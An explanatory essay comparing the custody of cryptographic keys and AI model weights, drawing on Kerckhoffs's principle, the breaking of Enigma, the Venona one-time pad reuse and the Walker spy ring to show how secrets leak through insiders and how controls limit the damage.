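# How model weights and cryptographic keys leak in custody, and what limits the leaks

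## Keys, weights and what it means to keep them

A cryptographic key is a string of bits that controls a cipher. Depending on the type of key, whoever has it can read encrypted text or sign a message so that strangers accept it as genuine. The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed layout of calculations that uses those numbers, they are enough to run the model. Keys and weights have little in common mathematically, but they are hard to protect for the same reasons. Both are data, so a copy works as well as the original, and their owners can't simply lock them away because people and machines need them for daily work.

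Custody of a key or a set of model weights is the responsibility for it from creation to destruction, including whenever it is copied, stored, transferred or used. A cipher that no mathematician can break still fails if a clerk sells the key or a contractor leaves it on a train, and weights can leak in the same ways. Here, a holder is any person, organisation or machine able to read or copy the secret. An insider is a holder, or someone else with legitimate access near the secret, who misuses that access, either unprompted or because an outsider pays, tricks or threatens them into it.

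### Kerckhoffs's principle

The reason so much hangs on the key goes back to the military telegraph. Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years on end. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The third was that correspondents could pass on the key and remember it without written notes, and change it whenever they liked. (The rest concern resistance to codebreakers, use over the telegraph, portability and ease of use.)

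Cryptographers now call the second requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives a modern wording, in which the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and a designer should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The American mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly as "the enemy knows the system". The principle forbids relying on a cipher's secrecy, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the cipher.

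Kerckhoffs's argument was more about people than mathematics. He objected to systems that depend on keeping secret the tables, code dictionaries and machines that an army has to hand out before anyone can encrypt anything. Even if subordinates are honest, he wrote, when too many people have such a system, any battle that one of them fights in may compromise it. He also gave the example of a Spaniard who, during Napoleon's war in Spain, stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

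Kerckhoffs's principle reduces the secret to something small and replaceable, but all the protection then depends on keeping that secret safe. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, compare a key to the combination of a safe, whose strength is irrelevant once a burglar knows the combination. Kerckhoffs also doubted that replacing keys would be as easy as it sounds. He thought the freedom to change them at will was essential, but a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through a long campaign.

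### What a thief can do with each kind of secret

An encryption key protects confidentiality. In the older arrangement, sender and receiver share one secret key; in the newer one, anyone can encrypt with a public key, but only the matching private key decrypts. A thief who has the shared or private key can read whatever it protects, including future messages and any old ones that someone recorded. With a shared key, the thief can also encrypt false messages and insert them into the traffic. The thief may not need to steal the key itself, because other keying material can be enough. Keying material includes keys and anything from which an operator or a program can set or derive them, such as printed key lists, one-time pads (sheets of random key, each for a single message), seeds (starting values from which software generates keys) and key files.

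A stolen signing key lets a thief sign as its owner, though it does not reveal any messages. Anyone can check a signature with the public half of the key, so a message, certificate, program or login token that the thief signs will pass as genuine. The theft also casts doubt on every signature the owner ever made with that key. In an example from Barker and Barker, a recipient gets a signed message on day 1 and later learns that a thief had the key from day 15. The recipient can still believe the message if it never left their possession, but the belief then rests on that record of possession, and the signature adds nothing by itself. Theft is worst for a certification authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns which public key. A thief with its signing key can issue false certificates and forge the lists that tell everyone which certificates to stop trusting.

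Access keys are simpler. An access key is a password, or a token that a program sends with each request. The receiving system can check the key but not who sent it, so a thief can do whatever the rightful user's account permits until somebody cancels the key. Cancelling it may take only a minute, but that does not retrieve anything the thief has already copied, and intruders often find other keys inside the system.

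A thief who steals model weights gets the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how developers might protect weights, names only two other things the thief needs, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, a little shorter than a word on average), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, for which RAND cites reported figures of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief also escapes supervision, because a developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts when the model runs on its own servers, but not when a copy runs on someone else's machine.

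### From creation to destruction

Secrets mostly leak in dull ways, and each stage of custody has its own.

A key should be created inside protected hardware, from a good source of randomness. If an engineer in a hurry generates it on a laptop instead, the laptop keeps a copy before anyone has recorded that the key exists. The equivalent for weights is a checkpoint, a snapshot saved during a training run. A late checkpoint forgotten on a scratch disk may be nearly as useful as the finished model.

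People then copy the keys or weights for backups, tests and colleagues in another office. The usual failure is that nobody records a test copy. Barker and Barker suggest listing in a key's metadata who shares it, so that whoever has to destroy the copies later can find them.

A stored secret can leak from a folder that the whole department can open because someone once needed access quickly and nobody tightened the permissions afterwards. A secret in transfer can leak when someone e-mails it to the wrong address or a courier opens the envelope. The guideline requires both the maker of a readable key and its recipient to trust whoever carries it. It also covers rotation, the practice of replacing a key on a schedule or after suspected exposure. Short-lived keys are generally safer, but according to the guideline, replacing keys more often can increase the exposure where people deliver them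 by hand, because each delivery is another chance of a mistake.

A secret is harder to protect in use than in storage because a computer normally needs it in readable form to use it. For example, a program may crash and write a key into an error log, which a support technician then opens. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device designed to prevent this by using a key on request without releasing it. Barker and Barker would prefer that no human ever see a readable key.

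A company that encrypted its records ten years ago still needs the old key to read them, so it copies the key to a backup disk and puts the disk in a storeroom that gets less attention every year. The guideline permits archiving many decryption keys but not private signing keys, because checking an old signature takes only the public key. An owner who uses one key for both decryption and signing has to keep it to read old records but destroy it because it can sign. This conflict is one reason the guideline calls for a separate key for each purpose.

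Deleting a file may leave its contents recoverable, including by someone who later buys the disk. Memory chips that store one key for a long time can also retain a trace of it. Even after a key has been thoroughly destroyed, it is worth keeping a record of its name, type and dates. If a copy turns up, the former owner can use the record to help work out what the key protected.

### Keys and weights compared

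A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, which a patient person can memorise and anyone with a phone can photograph. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up a terabyte or more. RAND based this figure on a 2023 estimate for GPT-4 and expected later models to be substantially larger. One terabyte is about thirty billion times the size of the key. Sending it out of the building takes about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second line and about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

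Model weights are too large to memorise, and network monitoring can detect a transfer of that size. RAND counts this in the defender's favour. The advantage is limited, because a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive and an engineer can remember the architecture.

Replacement is a much weaker remedy for stolen weights than for stolen keys. The owner of a stolen key can rotate it and revoke the old one by telling everyone who relies on it to stop accepting it. The thief can still read recorded messages that were encrypted under the old key, but the loss stops growing. Stolen weights can't be revoked because the thief can run them without anyone else's acceptance. The developer can train a new model at full cost, but the stolen one will still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. The developer can only hope that better models make it less worth having.

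Petitcolas concludes from Kerckhoffs's second and third requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. Weights are very hard to replace. They are perhaps closer to the code dictionary in Kerckhoffs's 1883 article, a bulky secret book that many officers had to share, than to the key. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up the dictionary, but an AI developer that wants to keep its model to itself can't give up secret weights. It can encrypt the weights file, which reduces the problem to protecting a 32-byte key while the file sits on a disk, but the weights still have to be readable somewhere when the model runs.

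The theft of a key or a weights file can also go unnoticed, because copying it leaves the original in place. Barker and Barker consider undetected compromise the worst kind for a key. Their precautions include logging every attempt to access a key, whether or not it succeeds, and giving each key a fixed period of use. When a key expires on schedule, the thief loses access to new traffic even if the owner never learns of the theft, provided the thief can't steal the replacement too. Weights don't expire, so their owner depends much more on the log and on someone reading it.

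### Why the number of holders matters

Suppose that each holder of a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given year, and that each one's luck is independent of the others'. The rate is invented for the sake of the arithmetic. With *n* holders, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of a leak within one year | Within five years |
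|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

Someone with a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a slip sounds thoroughly reliable. A thousand such people will more likely than not lose the secret by December. (The figure is 63% and not 100% because the one leak to expect on average is sometimes two or three, and in 37% of years there is none.)

The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders multiplied by the years they hold the secret, so twenty holders over five years carry the same risk as a hundred over one. Rotating keys divides that risk into separate periods, because a leak of last year's key exposes only last year's messages. For weights, the risk keeps accumulating for as long as anyone would still want the model.

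The table assumes that each holder's risk is independent, which is a simplification. Holders share an employer, a building and the same software, and a single fraudulent e-mail can fool ten of them in a morning. If leaks cluster like this while each person's own risk stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak in a year is lower than in the table, but years with leaks have more of them on average. Holders also aren't equally careful. If one of the hundred has a 5% chance of leaking, the yearly figure rises from 9.5% to 14%, and an attacker who can choose a target will look for that person. The table therefore shows how quickly small risks add up, but it isn't a forecast for any real organisation.

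An organisation can let fewer people hold a key or a model's weights without reducing how many can use them. People can have a hardware security module (HSM) sign data for them without ever seeing the key, and they can send questions to a model on its developer's servers without being able to copy its weights. Other methods split a key among several people or use a few guarded keys to control many lesser ones.

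Having too few key holders also causes trouble. Kerckhoffs tells of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer broke the cipher within a few hours. If the cipher had been stronger, they would have had to wait for the head of the cipher office, who had the key.

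## Enigma and the Soviet one-time pads, 1931 to 1945

Enigma was the main cipher machine of the German armed forces until 1945. It looked like a portable typewriter with 26 lamps in place of the type. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through three rotors to a fixed reflector, came back through the rotors by another path and lit a lamp. A clerk wrote down the letter on the lamp. Each rotor was a disc with 26 contacts on each side and irregular wiring between them. The right-hand rotor moved one step at every keystroke, so pressing the same key twice usually lit two different lamps. Anyone with a machine set the same way could type in the cipher letters and read off the message.

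### The daily settings

Operators received their settings as a printed table covering a month. For each day it gave the order of the three rotors, their starting positions, the position of a lettered ring on each rotor, and the cables on a plugboard that swapped six pairs of letters. Leaving the rings aside, three rotors can stand in 6 orders and each can start in 26 positions, which makes

6 × 26³ = 105,456

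combinations. Marian Rejewski, in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, a memoir that appeared in English in 1981, recalls that German specialists thought this too few and added the plugboard for that reason. There are 26! / (14! × 6! × 2⁶) ways to swap six pairs of letters, or about 100 billion. Multiplied together, the two figures give roughly 10¹⁶ settings, and an enemy who tried one every second would need more than 300 million years.

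The Germans correctly applied Kerckhoffs's principle when they concluded that an enemy who captured a machine still couldn't read anything without the key. But the large number of possible settings only measures the work of trying each one in turn, and the codebreakers didn't break Enigma that way.

### What Schmidt sold and how Rejewski used it

Hans-Thilo Schmidt was a former officer who had to leave the army after being gassed in the First World War. His brother Rudolf, later a general, found him a civilian post in the German cipher office. Schmidt then offered his services to French intelligence. *Helping Turing*, a popular account from History Hit, dates the sale to November 1931 and describes him as short of money. Over the next several years he met French agents in European cities and gave them copies of the Enigma manual, the operating procedures and lists of daily settings.

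The papers did not give the rotor wiring, according to Chalkdust's *How Polish cryptographers first broke the unbreakable cipher*, and neither French nor British codebreakers could make further progress with them. Captain Gustave Bertrand of French intelligence passed the papers to the Polish Cipher Bureau, where Rejewski, a young mathematician, was already working alone on the machine.

Rejewski had started from a German habit. The operator chose three letters as the key for each message, typed them twice at the day's setting, in case of bad radio reception, and sent the resulting six letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore always concealed the same letter, and so did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. From about 60 messages sent on the same day, Rejewski could chain these pairs into cycles. He then guessed that operators liked keys such as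 AAA and BBB, which turned out to be true, and could work out exactly how the machine scrambled the alphabet at each of the first six keystrokes. He called these six scramblings A to F. In his notation the first is

A = S H (P N P⁻¹) Q (P N⁻¹ P⁻¹) H⁻¹ S⁻¹

S is the plugboard, H the fixed wiring between the plugboard and the rotors, and N the right-hand rotor. Q is everything beyond that rotor, P allows for its one-step turn, and ⁻¹ marks an operation reversed on the way back. The equations for B to F are the same except that P² to P⁶ replace P. Rejewski had six equations with four unknowns and could see no practical way to solve them.

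The stolen papers included the daily settings for September and October 1932, which gave him S for every day of those months, so he could remove it from both sides. For H he first assumed the order of the keyboard, as on the commercial Enigma the Poles had bought. This mistake wasted so much time that the bureau nearly dropped the project. In December 1932 or soon afterwards he tried plain alphabetical order, which worked at the first test. That left only N and Q, and he could solve for both.

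He was also lucky that the dates fell in September and October. The army changed the order of the rotors once a quarter at the time, and the two months are in different quarters, so each had a different rotor on the right. The same method gave him the wiring of both, and he then worked out the third rotor and the reflector without much difficulty. The German manual also helped, because it printed a genuine message next to its encipherment under a stated key. Later editions used a made-up example.

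Rejewski concludes that the intelligence material from Schmidt was decisive, and his view carries a good deal of weight because he did the mathematics. He describes another route to the wiring, found later, but calls it imperfect and laborious. He doubts that his chief would have paid several people to follow it for long with no certainty of success.

The settings that Schmidt sold for those two months had expired by the time Rejewski solved the wiring, but the old lists still exposed it. The wiring was the same in every military Enigma (between 100,000 and 200,000 in wartime, by Rejewski's estimate), and the army could not change it without replacing parts in every machine. Rotation is ordinarily expected to limit the damage to the messages sent under the stolen settings, but here the damage extended beyond those two months.

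### Custody, design and habit

Schmidt's sale was a custody failure, but the Poles kept reading messages after 1932 by working out each day's new key from faults in the machine's design and in the way the Germans used it.

The design fault was that the plugboard changed which letters appeared in Rejewski's cycles but not the lengths of the cycles. A codebreaker who looked only at the lengths could ignore the 100 billion plugboard settings and consider only the 105,456 rotor settings that had originally worried the German specialists. The Poles built a device to measure the cycle lengths for each rotor setting and filed the results on cards. This took over a year, but afterwards they could find a day's key in 10 to 15 minutes. In November 1937 the Germans fitted a different reflector, and the Poles had to start the card file again.

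The cycles existed only because the procedure required operators to encipher the message key twice, and the operators added mistakes of their own. When their superiors banned keys of three identical letters, they began to avoid repeating any letter, which was also a pattern. Many messages opened with "ANX", the German for "to" followed by an X as a space. One officer of the Nazi party's security service encoded a message before having it enciphered, but left the word "ein" in plain German because his codebook didn't contain it. The Poles used that word to help recover the whole day's key. In a two-week count in early 1938, the Poles read 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted. Rejewski thought slightly more staff would have raised this to 90%.

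### Captured naval papers

The German navy was more careful. Its operators took letter groups from a printed book instead of choosing message keys freely, and disguised the groups with tables that replaced letters in pairs. To read the traffic, a codebreaker needed the tables as well as the day's settings. The navy printed its most secret papers in water-soluble ink so that a crew could destroy them by wetting them.

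This control depended on frightened crews remembering to use it. In March 1941 a British raiding party in the Lofoten Islands boarded the trawler *Krebs* and found the naval settings for February. In May the British took the June settings from the weather ship *München*, and two days later sailors from a British destroyer emptied the submarine U-110, whose crew had abandoned it because they thought it was sinking. The British took the July settings from another weather ship. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park could then read the navy's home-waters traffic in June and July with little delay, and they learned enough about the tables and the usual wording of messages to keep reading the traffic after the captured settings expired.

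The Atlantic U-boats moved to a separate key and a four-rotor machine in February 1942, and the British couldn't read their messages for about ten months. They regained access with the help of a codebook for short weather reports, which British sailors took from U-559 as it sank off Egypt that October. Two of the sailors drowned inside the submarine. The codebook was very useful even though it contained no Enigma settings, because it let the codebreakers predict what a weather report said and test possible settings against the prediction.

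### A page used once and a page used twice

The Soviet Union protected its diplomatic and intelligence telegrams with a system that had none of Enigma's design faults. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a codebook and wrote down its number. He then added random digits from a one-time pad, which only the sender and the receiver were supposed to have. He added digit by digit without carrying, so 9 + 3 gave 2. The receiver subtracted the same digits and looked up the resulting numbers in the codebook.

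Suppose that 0950 means "battleship" and that the next digits on the pad are 7318.

| | Code group | Pad | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0950 | 7318 | 7268 |
| Message 2, same page | 8402 | 7318 | 5710 |

An eavesdropper who has only the first message sees 7268. That could mean "battleship" if the pad digits were 7318, or it could be code group 8402 if they were 9866. For each of the 10,000 possible code groups, exactly one set of pad digits produces 7268, and since the pad is random, all of them are equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because nothing in the message distinguishes the right code group from the others.

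Now let another clerk use the same page for message 2. The eavesdropper subtracts one cipher group from the other, again without carrying:

7268 − 5710 = 2558

The pad has cancelled out, so 2558 is also the difference between the original code groups, 0950 − 8402. If message 2 is a routine telegram about cargo, the eavesdropper may guess that its group here is 8402, a common one meaning, say, "shipment". Adding 2558 gives 0950 for the other message. A single match proves little, but a wrong guess will soon produce nonsense further along the page, where a right one would keep producing sensible groups. The eavesdropper can then use each message to help read the other.

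### How the duplicates arose and how much they exposed

In 1943 the US Army's codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia began the project later named Venona, to see whether they could read Soviet telegrams the army had been collecting since 1939. Benson (1995), an internal history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), traces the breakthrough to October of that year. Analysts had the beginnings and ends of 10,000 trade messages punched on cards and ran them through sorting machines, which found pairs of messages that shared pad digits.

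According to the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short NSA account, the Soviet organisation that made the KGB's pads produced about 35,000 duplicate pages under the pressure of the German advance on Moscow, and sent the copies to widely separated users to limit the risk. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, calls the reasons for the duplication unknown and wartime pressure only probable. Both accounts agree on the distribution, which explains why nobody on the Soviet side noticed. A clerk could burn each page after using it, as required, while a trade official in another city worked from a duplicate.

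A change in KGB procedure made the duplicate pages easier to find. From May 1944, KGB messages included an unenciphered group of digits from the pad to show the receiver which page to use. That November, the analysts realised that if the same group appeared in the right place in two messages, both clerks had used copies of the same page.

Finding a pair let the analysts remove only the pad, and they then had to work out a codebook they had never seen. According to NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*, by the summer of 1946 they had recovered about 2,000 code groups but knew the meaning of only about 20. That December, the linguist Meredith Gardner read parts of two KGB telegrams, one of which was two years old and listed scientists working on the atomic bomb.

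The Americans and their allies kept at it until 1980 and translated about 3,000 messages, many only in part. NSA's *Venona Story* gives the share that they could read on several routes:

| Messages | Readable |
|---|---|
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1942 | 1.8% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1943 | 15% |
| KGB, New York to Moscow, 1944 | 49% |
| KGB, Washington to Moscow, 1945 | 1.5% |
| Naval intelligence, Washington and Moscow, 1943 | about 50% |

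The differences mostly reflect the number of duplicate pages, which was very small for the 1942 KGB messages and much larger by 1944. Where the Soviets had used a page only once, the translators marked the passage "unrecoverable", and such passages remained unread after 37 years of work. A captured codebook was not enough on its own to read the messages. Soviet officials at Petsamo, then in Finland, had burned only part of one before the Finns arrived in June 1941. The Americans obtained a photocopy in 1945 but didn't recognise which messages it belonged to until 1953, after another advance against the cipher.

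### What each side believed

Soviet telegrams went unread for some time after their one-time pads had stopped being secure, because American and British codebreakers believed such pads were unbreakable. The Americans stored the traffic unexamined until 1943. The British gave up on it after identifying it as one-time pad traffic. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later said that they had thrown away a roomful of it and regretted it.

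A former KGB courier told the FBI in 1945 that the KGB had heard something of the American effort in 1944. From 1945 the KGB also had an agent, Bill Weisband, inside Arlington Hall. As Benson observes, the Soviets could hardly get the old telegrams back. They could change their systems for the future, but otherwise they had to wait and see which of their spies the Americans identified.

The Germans stayed confident in Enigma through repeated scares. When supply ships and U-boats met the enemy too often for it to be chance, the naval command asked whether someone was reading its messages. The navy's communications service, which was responsible for the cipher, replied in 1941 and again in 1943 that this was very unlikely. The reviewers took captured papers seriously, but assumed that once a key list expired, the enemy would again have too many settings to search. Some German cryptographers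 saw theoretical ways to attack Enigma, but they didn't believe anyone would build the machinery.

The British encouraged the mistake by sending out aircraft to pretend to discover ships whose positions they already knew from decrypts. The Germans were also reading the Allied convoy cipher. Early in 1943 they found very accurate reports of U-boat positions in it, which they attributed mainly to radar and radio direction-finding.

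The Gestapo arrested Schmidt in April 1943, after his French contact betrayed him, and he died in custody that September. The Germans now knew that a man in their cipher office had been selling Enigma papers since the early 1930s. They kept the machine in service until the end of the war; by the reviewers' reasoning, the key lists he had sold had expired years before.

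## The Walker spy ring and military key accounting, 1967 to the 1990s

The US Navy of the 1960s, like the German armed forces before it, relied on cipher machines that were supposed to stay secure even if an enemy captured one. The most common was the KW-7, which enciphered teletype messages. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the services knew from 1968 that the KW-7 was compromised, but assumed that nobody could read their traffic without the key lists. They were probably right, but from about the beginning of that year the Soviet Union was buying the key lists from John Walker, a Navy communications specialist.

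Walker and the people he recruited supplied keys and other secrets for about 17 years. The Navy's records showed nothing missing, because Walker sold copies and then disposed of the originals as the rules required.

### Accounting for paper keys

A Navy key was usually a sheet of paper or a card. A key list was a single printed page with one month's settings for one network. The KWR-37, which received broadcasts from shore stations to ships at sea, took its key from cards that came in books of 34.

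Every copy had a title, a number and an effective period, the dates on which operators were to use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Billet Specialty*, a Navy training text, describes a central office of record that kept the accounts and two issuing offices that sent out the material. On each ship or base, a custodian signed for what arrived, locked it up, issued it to the operators and checked it against regular inventories. Under later Navy rules, each new watch supervisor also went through the list with a witness and paged through any open package to check that nothing was missing. After the effective period, the custodian destroyed the material and reported the destruction to the central office.

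An inventory can show that a key list is missing, but a list that someone has photographed still passes. A witness can confirm that the list was burned, but not that it was the only copy. Laura Heath, a US Army major, concluded in her 2005 master's thesis on the fleet broadcasts that the audits could not have detected copying even in theory. In her abstract, which appears in Schneier's blog post *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009), she also blames the number of people with access to keys and the division of responsibility among many organisations.

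### What Walker did with used keys

A declassified NSA history at the National Archives describes how Walker stole the keys. The person in charge of cryptographic security, who was often Walker, had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired. He copied the key cards before destroying them, and every few months he left the copies at a dead drop, a hiding place from which a Soviet agent could collect them without meeting him.

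The Soviet Union still wanted expired keys, because it recorded American radio messages on a huge scale and could decipher the recordings whenever the keys arrived. So Walker didn't need to hurry, and he never had to remove a key that anyone still needed.

Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, but he had already recruited a successor. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Whitworth* (1988), he recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and former Navy radioman, in a San Diego restaurant in September 1974. Walker testified that he told Whitworth the buyers might be the Mafia, allied countries such as Israel or the publishers of a reference book on warships. Whitworth rejoined the Navy and supervised communications on the island of Diego Garcia and then on an aircraft carrier. On the supply ship *Niagara Falls*, he was the custodian of keys used by several ships. Later,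 at a naval air station in California, he photographed keys in a van in the car park, and the Soviets paid $10,000 for the van.

The payments to Whitworth listed in the ruling total $332,000, matching the government's figure in *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, a 1986 press report. The NSA history gives about $400,000 for Whitworth and over $1 million for Walker. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who stole Navy documents. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 after following him to a dead drop in Maryland.

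The table lists the keys that the ring sold, according to the National Archives history, alongside the machines that North Korea captured on an American ship in 1968.

| Machine | Use | Captured in 1968 | Ring sold keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| KW-7 | Teletype | 2 | Yes |
| KW-37 | Fleet broadcasts | 3 receivers | Yes |
| KL-47 | Messages enciphered before sending | 1 | Yes |
| KG-14 | Fleet broadcasts, with the KW-37 | 4 | Not listed |
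| KG-13 | Key generator | None | Yes |
| KY-8, KY-28 and KY-38 | Tactical voice radio | None | Yes, as Walker admitted after denials |

### USS *Pueblo*

North Korean forces seized USS *Pueblo*, an intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), based largely on interviews with the returned crew, estimates that they had 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher equipment. They knocked components off circuit boards with hammers, but the room was too crowded for anyone to swing a sledgehammer properly, and most of the pieces stayed on the floor. By the time they reached the second KW-7, the North Koreans were aboard. The crew couldn't find a sledgehammer or an axe, so they threw its circuit boards at the wall. One crew member thought the machine could be repaired, except for a plugboard unit they had smashed.

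Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites an NSA finding that the capture compromised up to 80% of the ship's 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment.

Old keys caused much of the trouble. The Navy required custodians to destroy used material by the 15th of the following month (the 72 hours in Walker's case may reflect a later rule or different material). The *Pueblo* still had keys from November and December 1967. The Navy had mailed the ship a list of what to destroy, but the post office returned it undelivered. Custodians were supposed to meet the deadline even without the list, so officials in Washington presumed that the *Pueblo*'s custodian had done so.

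The day after the capture, they ordered everyone to stop using the main January keys, and they replaced the reserve keys by 1 March. But nobody reviewed the November and December traffic. By the time the crew came home in December 1968 and corrected the mistake, the Navy had destroyed much of its record of the broadcasts, so NSA could no longer work out what those keys had protected.

The January keys mattered less because the ship also carried the deciphered messages, which could be read without a key or a machine. The State Department's *Editorial Note* mentions a review of 7,000 to 8,000 such messages that the *Pueblo* had received before its capture.

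NSA's *Report on the Assessment of Cryptographic Damage* (July 1969) concluded that the loss of the machines alone posed no threat to future communications. NSA had designed them to withstand an enemy who understood them. The report added that the captured knowledge would greatly help anyone who secretly obtained keys, could identify the right circuit and had recorded its traffic with accurate timing. When the report was written, Walker had already been selling keys for at least a year.

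It is uncertain how closely the two cases are connected. According to the NSA history, there is no direct evidence that a KW-7 from the *Pueblo* went to the Soviet Union, but "ample indirect evidence" that it reached a research centre south of Moscow. The redacted release doesn't describe that evidence. The transfer seems plausible, since the Soviets had the keys and the recordings and would have wanted a machine.

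There is much less support for the claim that the Soviets arranged the seizure to get one. It comes from an interview with Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB officer, for a 1999 television documentary. Christensen, in *Review of Act of War*, quotes the crew's association as saying that its members were astonished by this conclusion. The dates don't help the claim either. NSA's history has Walker first contacting the Soviets in January 1968, which would have left them three weeks at most to see what he was offering and have a ship seized. (Other accounts date his spying from 1967, which would have left more time.)

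The Soviets could also have learned about American machines elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute mentions equipment lost in Vietnam, NSA defectors and Joseph Helmich, an Army warrant officer who began selling them details of a code machine in 1963. Walker's ring supplied technical documents too. *History of the TSEC/KL-7* (Rijmenants, 2025) reports that two warrant officers independently sold both the design and the key lists of the KL-7, another American cipher machine of the period. So even if the *Pueblo* had escaped, Walker's keys would probably have been worth buying.

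### How much the Soviets read

A month after the arrests, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the Navy, said the service had the problem "bounded" and could leave it behind. Then Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected that summer, told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher over a million messages.

This is the best-known estimate of the damage, and it is second-hand. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, notes that the KGB told Yurchenko about Walker only so that he could investigate how the Americans had caught Walker. Yurchenko returned to the Soviet Union in November 1985. NSA's historian adds that Yurchenko spoke of "thousands" of people working on the material, which nobody has confirmed. In 1994, a Russian source who claimed to have run the work said he had 25 people, who produced little each day.

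The two accounts may be closer than they look. A million messages over 17 years is about 160 a day. If 25 people had worked 250 days a year throughout, each would have handled nine or ten a day, which isn't absurd when a machine with the right key does the deciphering. But it would be odd to call that low output, and either source may have had reasons to exaggerate or play down the operation.

Smith, a US Navy captain, thinks the Soviets could have deciphered well over a million messages. He doubts most of them had much tactical value, because they were probably months old. In his view, the worst damage was what the Soviet navy learned about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. Rear Admiral William Studeman, a former director of naval intelligence, testified that the Soviets had probably read messages about ship locations, operations and plans, but nobody could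 say which ones. An expert witness at Whitworth's trial warned that the losses could tilt the strategic balance.

Smith also asks whether the Soviets read of the planned American raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam and warned their allies. The raid found no prisoners because the Vietnamese had already moved them. He gives two reasons for doubt: the Soviets may not have wanted to risk such a valuable source, and the North Vietnamese may have learned of the plan on their own.

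### Suspicion without a suspect

From the early 1970s, Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, occasionally saw signs that the Soviets knew things they shouldn't, such as Soviet ships turning up at the right place and time for exercises and weapons tests. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Smith compares this with the German navy's faith in Enigma. He suggests that NSA, which was responsible for both the ciphers and the rules for handling keys, may have preferred any explanation that didn't involve either.

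The declassified history complicates his case. NSA had learned that the KGB had set up a department in the late 1960s to recruit foreign code clerks, with 20 agents working on North Americans. Before NSA knew about Walker, a study under David Boak, its head of communications security, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable and that every effort should go into protecting them. NSA also worried that the Navy was sending too much traffic under the same keys. Above a certain volume, the KW-7 and KW-37 could be open to mathematical attack, and the Navy routinely sent six times that volume.

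NSA's technicians began designing a circuit board to protect the KW-7 at high volume. The board was a sensible fix for the mathematical weakness, but it would have made no difference to a buyer who already had the key.

### Which of Walker's steps each control blocks

The Walker case led to a decision in 1988 to emphasise two-person control. Under the Navy's version, no one, including the custodian, may hold protected keys alone or know both combinations to the safe that holds them. If two people had been present from when the safe was opened until the cards were destroyed, Walker couldn't have copied them unobserved during those 72 hours.

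Two-person control doesn't stop two people who are working together. Suppose that one sailor in a thousand would sell a key and the Navy paired people at random. Both members would be willing in only one pair in a million. But Walker chose whom to recruit, and he approached his best friend and his family. The control also fails if the second person signs the form without watching. Smith thinks that NSA's existing procedures would have been adequate if everyone had followed them.

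Stricter accounting also burdens units in the field. *The Communications Security Material System*, a Marine Corps University paper, argues that differences between the services' key-handling policies caused the Marines many problems in the Gulf War of 1990–91. It calls for a more usable and flexible system.

Changing keys more often would have done little against Walker. The Navy already changed its settings every day, but Walker copied the whole series. Hourly changes would mainly have given him more to photograph. Destroying used keys sooner helps more against a capture like that of the *Pueblo*, because the enemy finds less on board. NSA believed that if the old keys had not been on board, the capture would have posed negligible danger to any traffic beyond the paper messages on the ship.

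Separate keys for separate networks limit how much one holder can sell. The *Pueblo* was a single small ship, but by NSA's listing its leftover keys for November 1967 covered 34 major cipher systems, and those for January covered six. The Navy had only two basic networks for the KW-7 and KW-37, Atlantic and Pacific, so one key protected an enormous amount of traffic. After the Walker case, it divided the networks among four oceans, which also reduced the traffic under each key.

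There is some evidence that separation worked. The Naval Security Group, which did the Navy's codebreaking and interception, used different keys, and nobody in the ring had clearance for its material. According to the National Archives history, the Soviets are therefore unlikely to have read its communications. Separation protects less against a custodian who holds keys for many networks, as Whitworth did on the *Niagara Falls*. It also cannot be applied to a broadcast that every ship has to receive, because all the receivers need the same key.

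NSA also promised to replace older machines sooner with the KG-84, which could take its keys electronically, without anyone seeing them printed. In over-the-air rekeying, a control station enciphers the next key under one that the distant machine already has and transmits it by radio. The machine then deciphers and stores the new key. Electronic distribution would have blocked the central step in Walker's method, because there would have been no card to copy.

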